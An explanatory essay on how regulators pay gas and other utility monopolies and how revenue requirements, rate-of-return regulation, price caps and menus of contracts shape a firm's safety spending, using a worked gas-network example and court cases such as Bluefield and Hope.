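# Paying regulated firms to be safe without paying them to inflate costs

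## How regulators pay a firm, and why safety is hard to buy

In most markets, competition limits what a firm can charge. In a few industries, such as gas, electricity and water distribution, a public regulator instead sets the firm's prices or the revenue it may collect from customers each year. Firms in several of these industries run equipment that can kill people. How the regulator calculates a firm's revenue determines, sometimes by design and often by accident, whether the firm gains from reducing risk, from spending money or from saving it.

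### Why a regulator sets the price

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, writes the condition as

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

where C is the cost of producing a given output, Q is everything the market wants, and the q's are the outputs of k competing firms that together make up Q. In the simplest case a firm has a fixed cost F and a cost c for each further unit, so that its average cost, F/q + c, falls as it sells more. For a gas network F is mostly pipe in the ground. A rival that wanted to serve the same street would have to dig it up and pay F again.

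A firm in that position can overcharge. Joskow notes that holding a monopoly is not in itself illegal in the United States, so antitrust policy will not reliably hold the price down where the technology produces a monopoly. American governments began to regulate prices directly in the late 19th century. Since the 1970s they have deregulated much of what they once controlled, but they still regulate prices in important parts of the gas, electricity, water and telecommunications industries.

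### The revenue requirement

The regulator's main tool is the revenue requirement, the total that the firm may collect from its customers in a year:

Revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating cost covers what the firm uses up within about a year, such as labour and supplies. Depreciation spreads the price of long-lived assets over the years in which they wear out. The rate base is the value of those assets less accumulated depreciation, and the allowed return is the annual percentage that the regulator lets the firm earn on the rate base. Jamison, in *Rate of Return*, gives the example of a firm financed half by debt at 10 per cent and half by shareholders' money at 14 per cent. Its cost of capital, the annual percentage that investors require for financing it, is therefore 12 per cent. An allowed return of 12 per cent on a rate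 base of $30m comes to $3.6m a year.

The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Revenue Requirement* lists the same four components, which the commission forecasts for a "test year", typically the first calendar year in which the new prices will apply. The price is the total divided by expected sales. IPU-MSU (2017), a teaching handout from Michigan State University, defines the firm's return as authorised, not guaranteed. If costs exceed the forecast between reviews, shareholders absorb the difference. The regulator can also refuse to let the firm recover a cost from customers, which is called disallowance.

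In some jurisdictions an asset has to pass two tests before it enters the rate base. The investment must be prudent, meaning reasonable for a firm trying to minimise cost, and the plant must be "used and useful". Jamison gives the example of a neighbourhood with more distribution lines than it needs. Every line carries electricity, yet the regulator might leave some out of the rate base. An engineer might call the spare lines a safety margin. The "used and useful" test probably suits equipment that works every day better than equipment for an emergency that may never come.

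How a firm pursues safety depends a good deal on how the formula classifies the spending. A crew that walks the streets with a gas detector is an operating cost, which the firm recovers without profit. New pipe goes into the rate base, where it earns a return that covers the cost of financing it and may exceed that cost. This possible surplus is the source of capital bias, the tendency to choose asset-heavy methods.

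### The economic regulator and the safety regulator

A revenue requirement sets how much money a firm may recover, but not how safe it must be. In Britain, separate bodies regulate the two. The Office of Gas and Electricity Markets (Ofgem), the economic regulator, sets what energy networks may collect, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets and enforces safety rules. National Gas, which owns the national gas transmission system, answers to both. It describes the purpose of Ofgem's regime as simulating the effects of competition. Its meetings with HSE cover the regulations on gas safety and major accidents, as well as incidents and their investigation. HSE says it is not responsible for the security of gas supplies or the wider economic consequences of a shortage.

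The replacement of old iron gas mains shows the two at work. HSE requires the gas distribution companies to manage the risk from iron mains within 30 metres of a building, and to take those up to eight inches across out of use by the end of 2032. Ofgem sets the companies' allowances. Its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) fixed them at £14.6bn for the four companies over the five years from April 2026, £2.5bn less than they had asked for. Of that, £6.5bn is for replacing pipe, and HSE's mandatory programme drives 71 per cent of the replacement costs that the companies submitted. Changes in HSE policy were one reason the final allowances were £1.8bn higher than in Ofgem's draft.

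Where HSE does not require a pipe to be replaced, the companies must justify replacing it, and Ofgem accepts the case only if the benefits exceed the cost to customers by 2037. All four companies opposed this cut-off, arguing among other things that it risked disallowing work that safety required. Ofgem answered that nobody knows how much gas Britain will use in the 2040s. It gave the companies extra operating money to repair pipes that it would not pay to replace, and let them move the rest of their allowance towards the riskiest assets. Ofgem's impact assessment records a further complaint from SGN, one of the four, that the regulator had not assessed how the proposed cuts would affect the networks' ability to meet their safety obligations. A company that wants a larger allowance has every reason to say this, but it may also be right, and Ofgem cannot easily tell whether it is.

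The division of labour is imperfect, because Ofgem also requires networks to attend 97 per cent of suspected gas leaks within one or two hours, depending on the circumstances. Cadent and two SGN networks agreed to pay £8m after missing that target, according to NS Energy's *Three gas distribution operators to pay 8 million for missing callout targets*.

### Why safety is hard to buy

Regulators could intervene much less if customers could see how safe a firm was and paid accordingly. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, a survey that covers pipelines as well as roads, railways and airlines, explains why regulators cannot rely on this. Customers can see a firm's price but not its probability of an accident, and they learn almost nothing about that probability from completing one journey unharmed or cooking one dinner without incident. Savage argues that if customers were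 totally uninformed, every carrier would offer a low level of safety, because none could convince buyers that a higher price bought a safer service. Some firms also cheat. A company with a good reputation can cut its safety spending, keep charging the same price, and profit until customers find out. Savage suspects that carriers close to bankruptcy are the most susceptible to this. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety*, Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they offer. Gas customers are in an even weaker position than airline passengers because they cannot switch to another set of pipes.

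Much of the harm also falls on people other than the customer. An exploding gas main injures neighbours and passers-by as well as the household that bought the gas, and a firm that counts only its own losses will take fewer precautions than would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. Liability law only partly corrects this, because victims cannot always recover every kind of loss and the firm may not have the money to pay. Savage rates the transport industries on these failures and gives pipelines the worst rating for harm to others but a mild one for poor information, presumably because the companies that ship oil and gas in bulk are professional buyers. Households are not, so the mild rating probably understates the information problem in local gas distribution.

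Safety is also hard to buy because the firm pays for prevention now and on every day of operation, while the benefit is avoiding accidents that would have happened at random times in the future. Some managers heavily discount that future benefit.

Regulators also can't judge a firm's safety just by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. A network with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster has a 96 per cent chance of getting through 40 years without one. A network ten times as dangerous still has a 67 per cent chance. If both go 40 years without a disaster, regulators therefore learn little about which is safer. Berg, in *Introduction to the fundamentals of incentive regulation*, asks that a performance measure be verifiable, that it reflect the firm's own efforts, and that its design limit the influence of chance. A count of rare disasters is easy to verify, but it depends heavily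 on chance.

"Simulating competition" is therefore an incomplete goal for a regulator, since real competition under-supplies safety too. The regulator might instead act as an informed buyer on the public's behalf, but it lacks much of the information it would need. Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, distinguishes two things the regulator cannot see. One is what the job would cost a well-run firm, which depends on the technology, local prices and the places the firm has to serve. The other is how hard the managers are trying. The firm knows more about both, and it has a reason to exaggerate how much the job must cost, because a regulator that must keep the firm solvent will then allow it higher prices. With safety, the regulator also doesn't know the size of the risk. The firm's engineers know which joints are corroding, but to an outsider a request for money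 to fix them can look much the same whether the danger is grave or slight.

### Too little safety, too much cost

Joskow describes two extreme ways of paying a firm about which the regulator knows little. If the regulator repays all of the firm's costs, the firm makes no excess profit, but its managers have no reason to hold costs down. If the regulator permanently fixes a price in advance, the firm keeps every dollar it saves, so its managers will look hard for savings. But the regulator must set that price high enough for a firm with genuinely high costs to survive, which gives a firm with low costs excess profit. Joskow concludes that the best arrangement lies between the two, with the price depending partly on what the firm spends.

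A fixed price is likely to produce too little safety, because cutting inspections raises profit at once, while the accident the inspections would have prevented may come in 30 years or never. With full repayment, the public pays too much, because the firm has no reason to look for cheaper ways to remove a risk and some reason to inflate its costs. Berg similarly writes that, for service in general, repaying costs encourages firms to inflate them, while capping prices encourages firms to cut costs, which may lower quality.

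A firm can make both errors at once, by laying new pipe where there was little danger and dismissing the crew that would have found a leak elsewhere. The size of a safety budget is therefore poor evidence of how safe the firm is.

### A gas network with one risk and two remedies

An invented example puts numbers on the problem. A gas network has assets of $1bn. In any year it faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cause $6bn of damage. Its expected harm, the chance of an accident in a year multiplied by the loss, is

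1/1,000 × $6bn = $6m a year

Either of two measures would remove this risk completely. The firm can lay new pipe, which costs $100m and lasts 40 years, or it can run leak surveys for $4m a year of operating spending. To compare them one has to turn the $100m into a yearly sum. At a cost of capital of 6 per cent, the level payment that pays off $100m over 40 years is

$100m × 0.06 / (1 − 1.06⁻⁴⁰) ≈ $6.65m a year

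Under the revenue requirement, customers' payments would fall each year rather than stay level. Taxes aside, customers would pay $8.5m in the first year ($6m of return and $2.5m of depreciation) and $2.65m in the fortieth. Discounted at 6 per cent, these payments are worth the same as the level ones.

| Choice | Cost of the measure, $m a year | Expected harm left, $m a year | Total burden on society, $m a year |
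|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Leak surveys | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| New pipe | 6.65 | 0 | 6.65 |
| Both | 10.65 | 0 | 10.65 |

The best choice is to survey for leaks and leave the old pipe in place, because society gains $2m a year from the surveys and would lose about $0.65m a year by replacing the pipe. That loss is small enough that a higher estimate of the risk could erase it. If the true chance of an accident were 1 in 900, expected harm would be $6.67m and a new pipe would just pay for itself. The surveys are worth having unless the chance falls below 1 in 1,500, and they are a better choice than a new pipe however likely an accident is, because they remove the same risk for less money.

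Real choices are more complicated, because no survey finds every leak and new pipe brings other benefits, such as less escaping methane and lower repair bills. In the example, those benefits would have to be worth $2.65m a year for the pipe to match the surveys. The choice does arise in practice. Ofgem is putting £57m into new technology for finding and repairing leaks, and it expects a shift towards repairing and refurbishing mains, where that is safe and cost-effective, once the mandatory replacement programme ends.

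The firm's choice among these options depends on how it earns its money. There are four main arrangements. The regulator can reimburse the firm's safety spending and add a return on any part that becomes an asset. It can cap the firm's prices for several years, let the firm keep what it saves, and leave a safety regulator to enforce the rules. It can pay the firm for reducing expected harm, regardless of what the firm spent, if someone can measure the reduction. Or the law can make the firm liable for the damage an accident causes, although a network company with $1bn of assets cannot pay for $6bn of damage.

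## Repay the cost of safety, with a return on capital

Under the oldest of the four arrangements, the regulator repays the firm's safety spending and adds a return on the part that goes into long-lived assets. Economists call this cost-of-service or rate-of-return regulation. It has a poor reputation for controlling costs, but it has two advantages for safety. The firm gains nothing by skimping, and investors will finance long-lived assets cheaply.

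### The case for repayment

In the gas network example, leak surveys cost $4m a year. Under a fixed price, the managers can cancel them and keep the money. If the regulator repays actual costs, cancelling the surveys also lowers the firm's revenue by $4m. Shareholders then gain nothing from the cancellation, so an engineer who wants the surveys does not have to argue against the company's profit.

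The second advantage is cheaper finance. New pipe takes 40 years to pay back, so an investor who fears that a future regulator will refuse to pay for it will demand a higher return. If the cost of capital were 8 per cent instead of 6, the level payment for the $100m pipe would rise from $6.65m a year to $8.39m. If assured recovery makes the difference between those two rates, it saves about $1.7m a year on this project. Guthrie (2005), in *Regulating Infrastructure*, a survey of how regulation affects investment, points out that consumers carry the risk under pure rate-of-return regulation. This may be sensible, since each household's share of a bad investment is small, but it means that finance is cheaper partly because customers bear risk that investors would otherwise charge for.

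American constitutional law gives investors some of this assurance. In *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923), West Virginia's commission had valued a water company's property at $460,000 and allowed it 6 per cent after depreciation, or $27,600 a year. The U.S. Supreme Court found both the valuation and the percentage too low. It held that a utility is entitled to the return that investors generally earn, at the same time and in the same part of the country, on businesses with corresponding risks, but not to the profits of speculative ventures. The return should also be enough, "under efficient and economical management", to maintain the company's credit and raise the money it needs for its public duties. The Court added that low, uncertain or irregular income depresses the price of a utility's securities and raises the interest that investors demand.

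In the Hope Natural Gas case of 1944, the U.S. Supreme Court applied much the same standard and sided with the regulator. The Federal Power Commission had ordered Hope, a gas producer owned by Standard Oil, to cut its interstate prices by at least $3.6m a year. Hope wanted a return of at least 8 per cent on a rate base of $66m. The commission allowed 6.5 per cent on $33.7m, about $2.2m a year. The Court upheld the order because Hope could still attract capital and compensate its investors for their risk. It also held that courts should review a price order by its result, not by the regulator's method.

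Both decisions set a minimum for the allowed return, at roughly the cost of capital, but neither guarantees that a firm will recover the cost of a particular safety investment. The regulator has to estimate the cost of capital because nobody can observe it exactly. If the estimate is too low, the firm may be unable to borrow and may win in court, whereas an estimate that is too high makes each customer pay a little more. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, gives this lopsided risk as the reason the allowed return is typically above the cost of capital.

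### Why a return on capital favours assets

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out how a profit-seeking monopoly responds to a ceiling on its return, and applied the result to American telephone and telegraph companies. In their model the firm combines two inputs. K is capital, measured in dollars of assets, and L is labour, which stands here for all operating inputs. The wage is w, the cost of capital is r, and R(K, L) is the revenue from selling whatever K and L produce. Leaving out depreciation and taxes, the firm's profit is

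π = R(K, L) − wL − rK

The regulator sets an allowed return s and requires that

R(K, L) − wL ≤ sK

The left side is the money that remains after the firm has paid for labour. The regulator limits it to s for each dollar of capital. Corey (1971) quotes the theory's two conditions, which are that s must be higher than r but lower than the return the firm would earn without regulation. If s were higher than that return, the ceiling would make no difference.

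When the firm is at the ceiling, R − wL equals sK, so its profit is

π = sK − rK = (s − r)K

Profit now rises only with capital. If the allowed return, s, is 8 per cent and the cost of capital, r, is 6 per cent, each dollar of assets earns shareholders 2 cents a year after financing costs, and a dollar spent on wages earns them nothing.

That equation might suggest that the firm would buy assets without limit. In the model it stops somewhere, because it has to earn enough revenue to reach the ceiling, and customers buy less as the price rises. To find the stopping point, one attaches a value λ to the constraint. λ is the amount by which profit would rise if the regulator let the firm keep one more dollar than the ceiling permits. The firm then chooses K and L to maximise

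R(K, L) − wL − rK − λ[R(K, L) − wL − sK]

Write R_L for the extra revenue from one more unit of labour and R_K for the extra revenue from one more dollar of capital. At the maximum, a small change in either input makes no difference, which gives two conditions:

(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0

(1 − λ)R_K − r + λs = 0

λ is zero when the ceiling is too high to matter. It can never equal 1, because the second condition would then require r = s. As the regulator brings the ceiling down, λ therefore rises above zero but stays below 1. The first condition then gives R_L = w: the firm hires labour until the last hour just earns its wage, as any firm would. Rearranging the second gives

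R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

Since s is above r and λ is between 0 and 1, R_K is below r, so the last dollar of capital brings in less than it costs.

The extra revenue from an input is its marginal product (the extra output it yields) multiplied by the revenue from one more unit of output. Dividing one condition by the other cancels that revenue, leaving

MP_K / MP_L = [r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] / w < r/w

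where MP_K and MP_L are the marginal products of capital and labour. A firm that minimised its costs would make this ratio equal to r/w, so that the last dollar spent on assets yielded as much output as the last dollar spent on labour. The regulated firm goes past that point. With r at 6 per cent, s at 8 per cent and λ at one half, R_K comes to 4 per cent, so the firm chooses its methods as if capital cost 4 per cent when investors in fact require 6.

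Averch and Johnson also concluded that such a firm has a reason to expand into other regulated markets, even where it makes a loss. Its assets there increase the total on which it is allowed to earn a return, and it might drive out rivals with lower costs.

The lecture notes list several common misreadings of the result. The model compares the firm's methods with the cheapest way of producing the same output. It does not prove that the regulated firm is more capital-intensive than an unregulated monopolist, which would produce a different amount, or that regulation raises output. An unregulated monopolist minimises its costs, and the distortion appears only when the ceiling starts to bind. According to the notes, it becomes most severe as the regulator lowers s towards r. When s equals r, the firm earns the same whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer any method. A regulator that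 cuts the allowed return from 8 per cent to 7 lowers customers' bills for existing assets, but probably does not make the firm more willing to carry out leak surveys.

### The pipe and the surveys at an allowed return of 8 per cent

In the gas network example, investors require a return of 6 per cent. Suppose the regulator allows 8 per cent. In its first year the $100m pipe earns a return of $8m, of which $6m covers the cost of capital and shareholders keep the other $2m. The regulator repays the surveys at $4m a year, which leaves nothing extra for shareholders, so the firm chooses the pipe.

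The $2m surplus shrinks as the pipe depreciates. Discounted at 6 per cent, the surplus over 40 years is worth $20.8m on the day the firm lays the pipe. The table below shows everything as equal yearly amounts.

| Choice | Real cost, $m a year | Surplus to shareholders, $m a year | Customers pay, $m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak surveys | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| New pipe | 6.65 | 1.38 | 8.03 |
| Both | 10.65 | 1.38 | 12.03 |

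The pipe and the surveys remove the same risk, but customers pay twice as much for the pipe. Of the extra $4.03m a year, $1.38m goes to shareholders and $2.65m is wasted.

In the Averch–Johnson model, the prospect of losing sales as prices rise restrains the firm's spending, but that restraint is weak in this case. Households that heat with gas will not cut their use much because of the cost of one pipe, so the firm loses few sales by adding it to their bills. Only the regulator could stop the firm from doing so.

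This kind of capital bias involves no deceit, since the pipe is real and removes the risk. Cost padding, meaning spending or reporting more than the job needs, is a separate fault. If the firm pays a friendly contractor $130m for the same pipe, the extra $30m removes no risk. But if the regulator accepts the bill, the $30m enters the rate base and earns shareholders $0.6m above the cost of capital in the first year. An auditor who can compare contractors' prices has a fair chance of finding the $30m, but to object to the original $100m, the auditor would have to show that a different method would have worked as well.

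Managers can also let costs rise through slack, without trying to enlarge the rate base. Joskow writes that most policymakers mean this slack when they talk about the inefficiency of regulated firms. It affects spending on wages and repairs as much as spending on pipe.

A third possibility, gold plating, is similar to padding. The lecture notes describe a firm that buys assets which produce little or nothing. These assets raise the firm's permitted profit without adding output that it could sell only at a lower price. A safety device such as a shut-off valve also adds nothing to the amount of gas a company sells, so a regulator that looks only at output cannot tell a useful valve from a useless one.

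The distinction between capital and operating spending is partly a matter of accounting. Before 1923, Hope recorded about $12.6m of well-drilling costs, mostly for labour, rigs and hauling, as operating expenses. In 1923 West Virginia's commission told it to treat such costs as capital. Hope later asked the federal commission to include the old $12.6m in its rate base, but the commission refused, saying that customers would be paying for the same items more than once. A safety crew's wages could also be recorded as capital if the crew's work counted as part of a construction project. Some regulators now allow the same return on both kinds of spending.

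### When the allowed return falls behind

One reply from defenders of cost-of-service regulation is that the bias arises only when the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital, and sometimes it doesn't. The National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980), written for American state regulators, judged the conditions for the Averch–Johnson effect "considerably less likely" than they might once have been. Over the 1970s, utilities' profits on the rate base had stayed almost flat while inflation and interest costs accelerated.

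This defence is only partly reassuring. If the cost of capital in the gas example rose to 9 per cent while the allowed return stayed at 8, shareholders would lose $1m on the pipe in its first year. The firm would then avoid building new pipe, even where a survey could not do the same job. Whether it built too much or too little safety equipment would depend on the bond market.

### Delay between reviews

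Another reply is that the model leaves out time. Averch and Johnson assume that the regulator caps the firm's return. Guthrie objects that under rate-of-return regulation, despite its name, the regulator sets prices rather than the return, so the firm can earn more or less than the regulator intended. Guthrie's survey omits the model mainly for this reason.

Delay can reverse the firm's preference for pipe. Suppose the firm lays the $100m pipe just after a review, and the regulator doesn't count it until the next review, three years later. Customers pay nothing towards it in the meantime. The missed payments are worth $27.6m, which exceeds the $20.8m surplus and leaves shareholders about $6.8m worse off than if the firm had left the old pipe alone. With a two-year delay, they would still be $1.7m better off.

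The same delay gives the firm a reason to cancel the surveys. The regulator has set prices on the assumption that they cost $4m a year, so a firm that stops them keeps $12m over the three years before the next review, with a 99.7 per cent chance that no accident occurs in that time. Delay thus weakens the bias towards assets by giving up the main advantage of repayment, which was that a firm gained nothing by skimping on safety.

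How long the delay lasts is uncertain. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that economists largely agree on how a commission calculates prices once a hearing has begun, but it describes what brings a utility to a hearing as an open question. A firm that can ask for a review as soon as it finishes a large project will wait less than one that can't. Where the regulator uses a forecast year, as Wisconsin does, the cost of a planned pipe can go straight into prices. The delay then falls mostly on unplanned work, such as replacing a main found to be leaking a year after the review.

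A regulator can remove the delay with a charge that rises between reviews. Guthrie describes fuel-adjustment clauses, which let a firm pass on a set fraction of changes in fuel prices without a formal hearing. A surcharge for pipe replacement would do the same for the cost of new pipe. This is useful if the old pipe is dangerous, because the firm no longer loses money by replacing it early. But in the example, the surcharge would also restore the full $20.8m surplus on a pipe that the network does not need. If it covered only capital spending, the firm could still profit from cutting the survey crew's budget until the next review.

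### Prudence reviews

Regulators can also apply the prudence test to what the firm bought, and disallow any spending that fails. Joskow lists the tools American regulators have for this: uniform accounts, access to the firm's books, audits, and public hearings in which other parties can challenge the firm. He thinks regulators used the information much less effectively than they could have.

The legal standard has traditionally favoured the firm. In *Southwestern Bell Telephone Company v. Public Service Commission of Missouri* (1923), decided three weeks before Bluefield, the U.S. Supreme Court considered about $174,000 that Southwestern Bell had paid its parent, the American Telephone & Telegraph Company, for equipment rental and services. Missouri's commission had refused to count the sum as a cost. The commission had good reason to scrutinise the payment, because one part of a group was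 charging another and customers were paying. The Court still overruled the commission. It saw no sign of bad faith, and it held that a regulator may not substitute its judgment for that of the company's directors unless they have abused their discretion.

Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result but wanted a different rule, under which investors would earn a return on the money they had prudently invested. In a footnote, he defined prudent investment generously, saying that regulators should exclude spending that was dishonest, obviously wasteful or imprudent, but should presume every investment reasonable until someone shows otherwise.

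The $100m gas pipe would probably pass that test. It works, it removes a risk worth $6m a year, and the company's engineers can truthfully say that new pipe is safer than old. To call it imprudent, the regulator would need to know that leak surveys would have removed the same risk, and have an estimate of the accident probability precise enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 900, the probability at which the pipe would pay for itself. Few regulators will have either. They could challenge the contractor's extra $30m much more easily. Prudence reviews therefore guard reasonably well against padding but poorly against capital bias, at least where the unnecessary asset makes people somewhat safer.

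### Disallowance and the nuclear plants

The largest test of disallowance was in American nuclear power. Utilities began many plants in the 1970s and did not complete them until the late 1980s. By then, the high oil prices and growing demand that had been expected to justify the plants had not appeared, and many of the plants had cost far more than planned. Regulators let the utilities recover only part of the money. Guthrie puts the total disallowed at about $19bn.

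Safety accounted for much of the overspending. The National Regulatory Research Institute reported in 1980 that more than two-thirds of the nuclear plants it reviewed had cost over twice their first estimates. The real cost of nuclear capacity rose about 14 per cent a year for plants completed between 1971 and 1978. Part of the increase paid for better earthquake protection and emergency cooling, and part for the inefficiency of fitting such systems into plants already designed and under construction. The institute thought that equally tough but more stable design rules might have saved up to 10 per cent of a plant's cost, and that better management might have saved 4 to 8 per cent at some plants.

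A regulator reviewing one of these bills had to separate those parts years later. The institute advised disallowing unnecessary costs where the regulator could identify them, since this would put healthy pressure on later decisions. It warned that toughness alone would not help where nobody could identify them with reasonable precision. If a regulator disallows costs indiscriminately, a firm learns that it may not get its money back, whatever it builds.

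A firm may decide not to invest even if it expects the regulator to refuse only a small share of the cost. In the gas example, at an allowed return of 8 per cent, customers' payments for the $100m pipe are worth $120.8m to the firm. If the firm expects the regulator to refuse more than about 17 per cent of the cost, those payments no longer cover the investment and the firm won't lay the pipe. This prevents spending on pipes the network doesn't need, but it also stops pipes the network needs badly. As the U.S. Supreme Court observed in Bluefield, uncertain income also makes investors demand a higher return, so the projects that go ahead cost more.

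After the disallowances, utilities cancelled many plans for further nuclear plants, though some of those cancellations would have come anyway because of changes in oil prices and demand. In *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, Lyon and Mayo (2005) tried to establish whether investors took the disallowances as a sign of opportunism or as punishment for bad management. Regulators can act opportunistically because a company cannot take away a plant once it is built, so they can refuse to pay for it and still have the electricity. Opportunism would give every utility under the same commission reason to fear that it would be next, while well-run utilities would have less to worry about if regulators were only punishing bad management. Lyon and Mayo therefore looked at investment by all the firms in each jurisdiction, including those that had lost nothing, and found little evidence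 of opportunism.

This is fairly encouraging for disallowance, because it suggests that regulators can refuse large sums without frightening every firm they oversee. It is weaker support for disallowing safety spending. When a nuclear project ran over by hundreds of millions of dollars, the regulator could compare the final bill with the original estimate, but that comparison would not reveal the waste when a gas company replaces sound pipe on time and on budget.

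### A fee set as a percentage of cost

The Averch–Johnson firm earns its surplus only on capital. A contract that pays the contractor's costs plus a percentage of those costs extends the reward to everything. If C is the cost and f the percentage, the buyer pays

C + fC

and the contractor's profit is fC. In the regulated firm's profit, (s − r)K, the investors' required return r at least comes off first, and wages earn nothing. Under the percentage fee each extra dollar adds to profit, whether the contractor spends it on steel, overtime or consultants.

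At a fee of 5 per cent, a contractor who lays the $100m pipe earns $5m. If the bill grows to $150m, the profit grows to $7.5m. If the contractor finds a way to do the job for $80m, the profit falls to $4m, so the contractor loses $1m by saving the buyer $20m. Even an honest contractor choosing between two defensible designs will earn more from the more expensive one, and can describe it as the more cautious choice.

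Southwestern Bell, a telephone company, paid 4.5 per cent of its gross revenue to its parent. Under cost-of-service regulation revenue follows cost, so an unnecessary expense that the regulator accepted would have raised the parent's fee too.

A fixed fee removes the reward for spending more. If the buyer repays the pipe's cost and adds a fixed $5m, the contractor earns $5m whether the pipe costs $80m or $150m. But the contractor still gains nothing by saving money, and both sides must agree on the size of the job before it starts, or the contractor will ask for a larger fee each time the work expands.

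Safety work often expands. The National Regulatory Research Institute found that builders of power plants had turned to cost-plus contracts largely because regulatory requirements made the scope of the work unpredictable. The institute considered a fixed price practical only when engineers had done at least 80 per cent of the design before contractors bid. It recommended dividing large projects into small, well-defined packages that a contractor could price, and having the utility supervise the rest closely. It estimated that a major utility might need a construction staff ten times as large to do this.

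## Cap the price and enforce safety separately

Under a price cap fixed for several years, the firm keeps whatever it saves, whether by hiring a cheaper contractor or by cancelling a leak survey. The arrangement therefore depends on a second body to enforce a legal safety standard.

### The cap on British Telecom

In 1982 the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone monopoly, and had to decide how to control BT's prices. The Department of Industry proposed maximum and minimum rates of return, reassessed every five years. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, thought rate-of-return regulation had worked badly in the United States and proposed a profits levy that would vary with output. Ministers asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, to compare the two schemes.

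Littlechild (1983), in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability*, recommended neither. The report proposed a cap on the average price of services that faced little competition, such as line rentals and local calls. For five years, that average could rise each year by no more than

RPI − X

where RPI is the percentage increase in the retail price index, a measure of inflation, and X is a number fixed in advance. If inflation is 5 per cent and X is 3, prices can rise by 2 per cent.

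In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls adapting the formula from a bond that BT's own financial advisers had helped to design, partly because BT would then find it hard to object. The formula's main attraction was that it left the regulator little to do, with no need to forecast costs or decide what profit was fair. Littlechild claimed only that it interfered least with the rewards for efficiency that private ownership and competition would bring, not that it contained any special reward of its own.

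Littlechild expected the government and BT to settle X in a few weeks, but they took about 15 months. BT wanted zero, or at most 1, while the Treasury wanted 3 to 5, and perhaps as much as 7.5. The government announced its decision in May 1984. According to Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary debates, X would be 3 for five years, and the cap would cover long-distance calls as well as local calls and rentals.

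The cap was meant to be temporary. On the day the report came out, a minister told Parliament that Littlechild saw it as a safeguard needed only until competition developed (Hansard, 1983). Littlechild and Michael Beesley, another economist who advised the government, wrote that year that such a cap was inappropriate where nobody expected competition. But the government capped the prices of British Gas in 1986 and of the water companies in 1989, although rivals were unlikely to build competing networks of mains. By then Littlechild favoured a cap for water too, because he thought it was simpler than rate-of-return regulation and less likely to encourage high costs.

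Where a monopoly is permanent, the regulator has to reset the cap, usually about every five years. It lowers or raises the price based on what the firm now spends or expects to spend. Customers receive the firm's savings at that point.

Regulators have also adjusted the formula for costs that the firm cannot avoid. British Gas could pass on the cost of the gas it bought, which was nearly half its total costs, according to the World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* The water companies had to meet stricter quality standards, so the government let their prices rise 3 to 7 percentage points a year faster than inflation for the first five years. A cap can thus pay for a legal standard if the regulator knows roughly what meeting the standard will cost when setting the price.

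### How much of a saving the firm keeps

Joskow gives a general payment rule that covers both price caps and the repayment of costs:

R = a + (1 − b)C

R is the firm's revenue, C is what it actually spends, and a is a fixed sum that does not depend on its spending. The remaining term, b, is the incentive strength, the share of each dollar saved or overspent that the firm itself keeps or bears. Subtracting C from both sides gives the firm's profit:

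R − C = a − bC

If the firm cuts its costs by $10m, its profit rises by b × $10m and customers get the rest.

| Incentive strength, b | Arrangement | Firm keeps, $m | Customers receive, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full repayment of costs | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Equal sharing | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Price cap | 10 | 0 |

A real cap has a b of 1 only until the next review. At a cost of capital of 6 per cent, a permanent saving of $10m a year is worth about $167m. A firm that finds it at the start of a five-year cap keeps the first five years' savings, worth $42m, or about a quarter of the total. If the firm finds it a year before the review, it keeps less than 6 per cent. Joskow reports that firms appear to try hardest to cut costs early in each period and to ease off as the review approaches.

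By contrast, a firm that postpones $10m of repairs in the fifth year keeps the full $10m until it does the work. If the regulator includes those repairs in the next cap, customers pay for them twice. A five-year cap therefore rewards delay much more strongly than lasting efficiency.

### Menus of contracts

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, whose theory Joskow summarises, showed that a regulator can usually do better by offering the firm a choice of several contracts than by setting a single fixed price.

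Suppose a regulator wants a company to replace some old gas mains. The regulator knows the job would cost an efficient company either $80m or $100m, depending on the ground, but only the company knows which. With a single fixed price, the regulator has to pay $100m, and a company with easy ground makes $20m. The regulator could instead offer a choice between a fixed price of $85m and full repayment of costs. A company that expects to spend $80m takes the fixed price and earns $5m, provided its managers value that profit more than an easier life under repayment. A company that expects to spend $100m would lose $15m on the fixed price, so it chooses repayment. Its managers then have no reason to economise, and the bill might rise to $105m.

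The regulator pays $85m or $105m. If the two cases are equally likely, it pays $95m on average, $5m less than the single price. But if fewer than one company in four has easy ground, the waste under repayment costs more than the regulator saves on those companies, and the regulator should go back to the single fixed price.

When there are more than two possible costs, the regulator can sort companies more finely by adding a third contract. This one pays $44m plus half of whatever the company spends, so b is 0.5 and the company's profit is $44m − 0.5C. A company expecting to spend less than $82m will choose the fixed price, one expecting between $82m and $88m will choose to share costs, and one expecting more than $88m will choose repayment. The regulator can therefore tell from the choice roughly what the company thinks the job will cost. The full theory has a continuous range of such contracts,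 in which stronger incentives come with larger fixed payments.

Menus have a weakness where safety matters. A company may expect low costs because the ground is easy, or because it intends to skip inspecting the joints. In both cases, it would choose the fixed price.

### One allowance for all spending

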